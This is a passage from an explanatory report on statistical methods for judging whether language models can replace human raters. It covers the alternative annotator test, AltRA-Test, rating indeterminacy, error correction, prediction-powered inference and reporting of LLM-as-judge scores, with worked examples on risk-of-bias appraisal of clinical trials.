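Here n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. A strongly negative t gives a low p-value, which is evidence that the model falls short by less than ε.
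4. Repeat this for each person, and correct for the number of tests, since each extra test raises the chance that the model wins by luck. With m people, sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the i-th with (i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below this limit. The model beats the people with the i smallest p-values.
5. The winning rate is the share of people the model beats. The model passes if it beats at least half.

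Calderon and colleagues recommend using at least three human raters. Each should rate at least 30 items, the minimum for the t-test, and 50 to 100 are usually enough. They suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more to replace and are usually more reliable.

The choice of margin can decide the result. Calderon and colleagues tried a range of margins on four models. Nearly all the models passed on nearly every data set when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. The suggested values also allow a model the largest shortfall where the human raters are most expert. That makes sense if the main concern is cost, but it makes much less sense if a wrong rating could let a flawed trial into a medical review.

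### An invented example with three experts

All the numbers in this example are invented. Experts A, B and C and a model each rate 100 research reports as sound or unsound. The experts are unanimous on 70 reports, and the model gives the opposite rating on 16 of those. On the other 30, one expert disagrees with the other two: A on 6 reports, B on 9 and C on 15. The model agrees with the majority on 3, 6 and 12 of these, respectively.

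When A is the expert left out, both A and the model are compared with B and C. They tie on the 24 reports where B and C disagree, because any rating matches exactly one of the two. Of the 76 reports where B and C agree, A does better on the 16 where the model disagreed with all three experts, and the model does better on the 3 where it agreed with B and C but A did not. A and the model tie on the rest.

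| Expert left out | Expert matches better | Model matches better | Gap (d) | p-value with ε = 0.2 | Limit after correction | Model beats this expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.049 | 0.027 | No |
| B | 16 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.018 | Yes |
| C | 16 | 12 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.009 | Yes |

The model beats two of the three experts and passes. Without the correction, it would also have beaten A, since 0.049 is below the usual limit of 0.05.

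"Beats" overstates the result, because every expert did better than the model more often than the reverse. The experts agreed with one another on 76 to 85 reports, depending on the pair, while the model agreed with each of them on only 66 to 75. The model passes because the margin of 0.2 allows a gap of up to 20 points. With a margin of 0.15, it would not beat any of the experts on the same ratings.

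Calderon and colleagues compare models by the average of ρ(model) over all the people left out, which is 0.84 in this example. With three raters, the winning rate can take only four values, so it is too coarse to rank models.

### Why two raters are too few

When two people disagree, their ratings don't show which of them is unusual. On a yes/no item, the model must agree with one of them, and it gets credit for doing better than the other, whichever answer it gave. With three raters, every such disagreement is two against one, and the model gains only by agreeing with the majority. Two raters also make the test easier to pass, because the model has to beat only one of them to beat half. Calderon and colleagues say that the formulas still work with two people but that the result is less reliable, because there is no consensus among the remaining raters to match.

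The 2024 benchmark by Woelfle and colleagues has this problem, since only two people rated each paper. On PRECIS-2 they gave different ratings on 43 percent of items, so much of the comparison would depend on items where nobody can tell which human was the outlier. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test for a single trusted expert, which compares how closely the model and less expert people match that expert. But the consensus can't serve as that expert, because the two raters wrote it themselves.

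A third person could fix this by rating a sample of the same papers. The sample should include many papers, because the t-test treats items as independent and the 11 AMSTAR ratings of a single review are not independent of each other.

A few of the studies described earlier had enough raters for the test. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, could have run it with their three panel members and ChatGPT o3, but the article's table of ratings gives only the panel's final decisions.

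### Which models pass

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten data sets. None of the tasks involved rating research studies. On nine data sets, at least one model passed the test with at least one version of the prompt. The exception involved comparing chatbot conversations.

A model could pass on one part of a task and fail on another. With photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour, such as whether the lesion had a bluish glow, but had trouble judging whether its shape was asymmetric. A test of the total score would have hidden this difference. This is a reason to test an appraisal tool on each domain separately, although each domain then needs enough ratings of its own.

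The test requires the same people to rate many of the same items, which is rare in systematic reviews, where each team rates its own trials. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It still needs at least three human ratings per item, but they can come from different people for each item. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the model's rating, and measures how much agreement changes. The model passes if the data show that the swap raises disagreement by less than a tenth. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement after the swap must stay above 0.56.

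Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets. With their default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a data set about loneliness, where human agreement was highest, at 0.90.

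One data set had known correct answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. People labelling its small photographs were right 94 percent of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate. Eight of them passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test picks the right models when people are mostly right, but little evidence of how well it works on tasks like RoB 2, where people often disagree.

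### Weak raters and shared mistakes

A model can pass this test easily when the experts agree poorly with each other. In the extreme case, three experts and a model all decide by tossing a coin. When one expert is left out, that expert and the model each match the other two experts better on about one report in eight, so the expected gap between them is zero. With 100 reports and a margin of 0.2, the model would almost always pass, although its ratings contain no information.

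Calderon and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how well the humans agreed, and to use a smaller margin and more items when agreement is low. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random never passed the test when human agreement was above 0.1. They advise against running the test when agreement is below 0.2. In the first RoB 2 experiment by Minozzi and colleagues, agreement on the overall rating was 0.16, so by this rule that team should have improved its human ratings before asking whether a model could replace one of the raters.

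Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. If all three experts and the model overlook the same flaw, the test records a tie. If the model finds a flaw that all three experts missed, the test counts this against the model. In the invented example, the model may have been right on some of the 16 reports where it contradicted unanimous experts. Adam and colleagues found real cases of this among their disputed risk-of-bias ratings. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical ratings, a model that always gives the majority answer gets a perfect score. The test can therefore identify a good substitute for a human rater, but it can't identify a model that finds flaws the humans miss.

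When human ratings are lopsided, a model can pass the test by giving most items the most common score. In one data set, experts gave 89 percent of summaries the top score for factual consistency. A small model from Mistral AI passed the test on factual consistency because it also gave the top score most of the time. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare ratings.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

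Two raters can hold the same view of an item and still give different answers. When a trial report leaves out a detail, for example, a rater may think both "probably no" and "no information" are reasonable, but RoB 2 allows only one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

Suppose three experts and a model all think that 20 of 100 reports could reasonably be called either sound or unsound. When forced to choose, the experts say "sound" and the model says "unsound". The model loses to every expert on all 20 reports, which uses up the entire margin of 0.2, even though all four raters hold the same view of those reports.

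Guerdan and colleagues compared two ways of asking raters for a judgment. Under forced choice, a rater picks one answer. With response sets, the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, choosing a model by its forced-choice agreement with people could yield one that performed up to 31 percent worse than the model chosen by response sets. In an earlier version of the analysis, with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked best at judging toxic text under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked second worst, but Mistral Small ranked best when response sets were used.

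These results depend on simulated human response sets, because the researchers had real ones only from the models. The simulations varied how often a person who answered "no" would also have accepted "yes", so the size of the error in practice depends on how often people really find both answers reasonable. But the models clearly differed in how they chose among answers they thought were acceptable, and there is no reason to expect people to choose the same way as any particular model.

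The best remedy is to tell raters what to do when two answers seem reasonable, for example by adding a "maybe" option with a clear definition. Minozzi and colleagues did something similar in their instructions to raters. When such instructions are impossible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets. A team that already has forced-choice ratings can collect both forced-choice ratings and response sets for a small sample, then use them to estimate the response sets for the remaining items. In the simulations, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. If a team can't collect even that sample, Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing how the humans' and the model's answers are distributed on each item, instead of single answers.

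### Correcting an average for rater error

A researcher who only wants to know what share of trials in a field are at high risk doesn't need each rating to be right. If the model's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the total. Let p be the true share of high-risk trials. The model flags some of them correctly and some of the other trials by mistake:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

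Solving for p gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the comparison by Gandhi and colleagues, ChatGPT o3 flagged 17 of 50 trials, or 34 percent. It flagged 5 of the 11 trials that the human panel had rated high risk (sensitivity 0.455) and cleared 27 of the other 39 (specificity 0.692). The corrected rate is (0.34 + 0.692 − 1) / (0.455 + 0.692 − 1), or 22 percent, which is exactly the panel's rate.

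This is not evidence that the correction works, because the error rates come from the same 50 trials and the formula has to return the panel's figure. It also does not show whether the panel was right. The original meta-analyses rated six of these trials as high risk. The model flagged three of those six and 14 of the other 44. With error rates calculated from those ratings, the formula returns the meta-analyses' figure of 12 percent.

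The correction is useful only for trials that no human has rated, but its estimates for those trials are imprecise. The formula divides by 0.147, which multiplies any sampling error in the observed rate by nearly seven. Suppose the model rates 1,000 new trials and flags 34 percent. The corrected rate is 22 percent, with a margin of error of about 20 points, compared with about 3 points for the observed rate. If the model flagged 40 percent instead, the corrected rate would be 63 percent. If it flagged less than 31 percent, the corrected rate would be negative.

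Even this assumes that the error rates are exactly right, but the sensitivity comes from only 11 trials. If the model had found four of them instead of five, the estimate for the 1,000 new trials would be 58 percent. If it had found six, the estimate would be 14 percent.

A more accurate rater makes the correction much more stable. The denominator is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a balanced accuracy of 90 percent multiplies the sampling error by only 1.25. ChatGPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 72 percent in the studies by Rose and colleagues and by Taneri, which gives a factor of about 2.3. At 50 percent, the denominator is zero and the ratings contain no information about risk, so no correction is possible.

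The error rates also have to be the same in the new trials as in the old ones. That is doubtful if the new trials come from another field or are reported in less detail.

### Prediction-powered inference

A safer method is to have people rate a random sample of the new trials. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to combine a small set of human ratings with a large set of model predictions. The resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model's accuracy.

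In the simplest version, researchers take the model's average on the large set and subtract its average error on the human-rated sample. Suppose a model flags 34 percent of 1,000 trials. People rate another 100 trials chosen at random from the same field and flag 22 percent, while the model flags 35 percent of the same 100. The model's rate on this sample is 13 points too high, so the estimate for the field is 34 − 13, or 21 percent.

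*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula, with a weight λ that controls how much the model's ratings count:

estimate = λ × (model's average on the unrated items) + average of (human rating − λ × model's rating) on the human-rated items

The estimate is the human average when λ is 0 and the simple version above when λ is 1. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is biased, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the human ratings alone.

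How much human work this saves depends on the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones. In the study by Gandhi and colleagues, the correlation between ChatGPT o3's and the panel's ratings of whether a trial is at high risk is only 0.13. With the best λ, about 0.11, an unlimited number of ratings from the model would reduce the variance of the estimate by less than 2 percent. An estimate from 50 human ratings plus the model's would be about as precise as one from 51 human ratings alone. Giving the model full weight would double the variance compared with using only the human ratings.

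In Taneri's study, ChatGPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with Cochrane's. By the same calculation, 50 human ratings plus the model would be worth about 60 human ratings. Both correlations come from small samples, but neither model would save much human work on this task. With a correlation of 0.8, 50 human ratings plus the model would be worth about 139.

### Reporting scores from automated graders

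Many developers publish a grader's average score as if it were the true average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that such scores are generally biased and usually come without confidence intervals. They estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the grader have rated.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) includes a reporting checklist under which researchers should state whether and how they corrected the scores, the size of the calibration set, and what the confidence intervals cover. An interval might reflect the choice of test items, the choice of calibration items, random variation between runs of the grader, or all three. Researchers should also publish the grader's sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals for both.

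Another item on the checklist is to avoid using one calibration set for several AI systems without a good reason. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two systems each write 100 papers, of which 20 are good. A grader passes 80 percent of each system's good papers, but it also passes 10 percent of the first system's weak papers and 20 percent of the second's, perhaps because the second writes better prose. The raw pass rates are 24 and 32 percent. If the developers correct both rates using the average specificity of 85 percent, they get 14 and 26 percent. The correction widens the gap from 8 points to 12, even though both systems write the same share of good papers.

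Separate calibration sets would remove the gap, but they require people to rate work by every system in the comparison.
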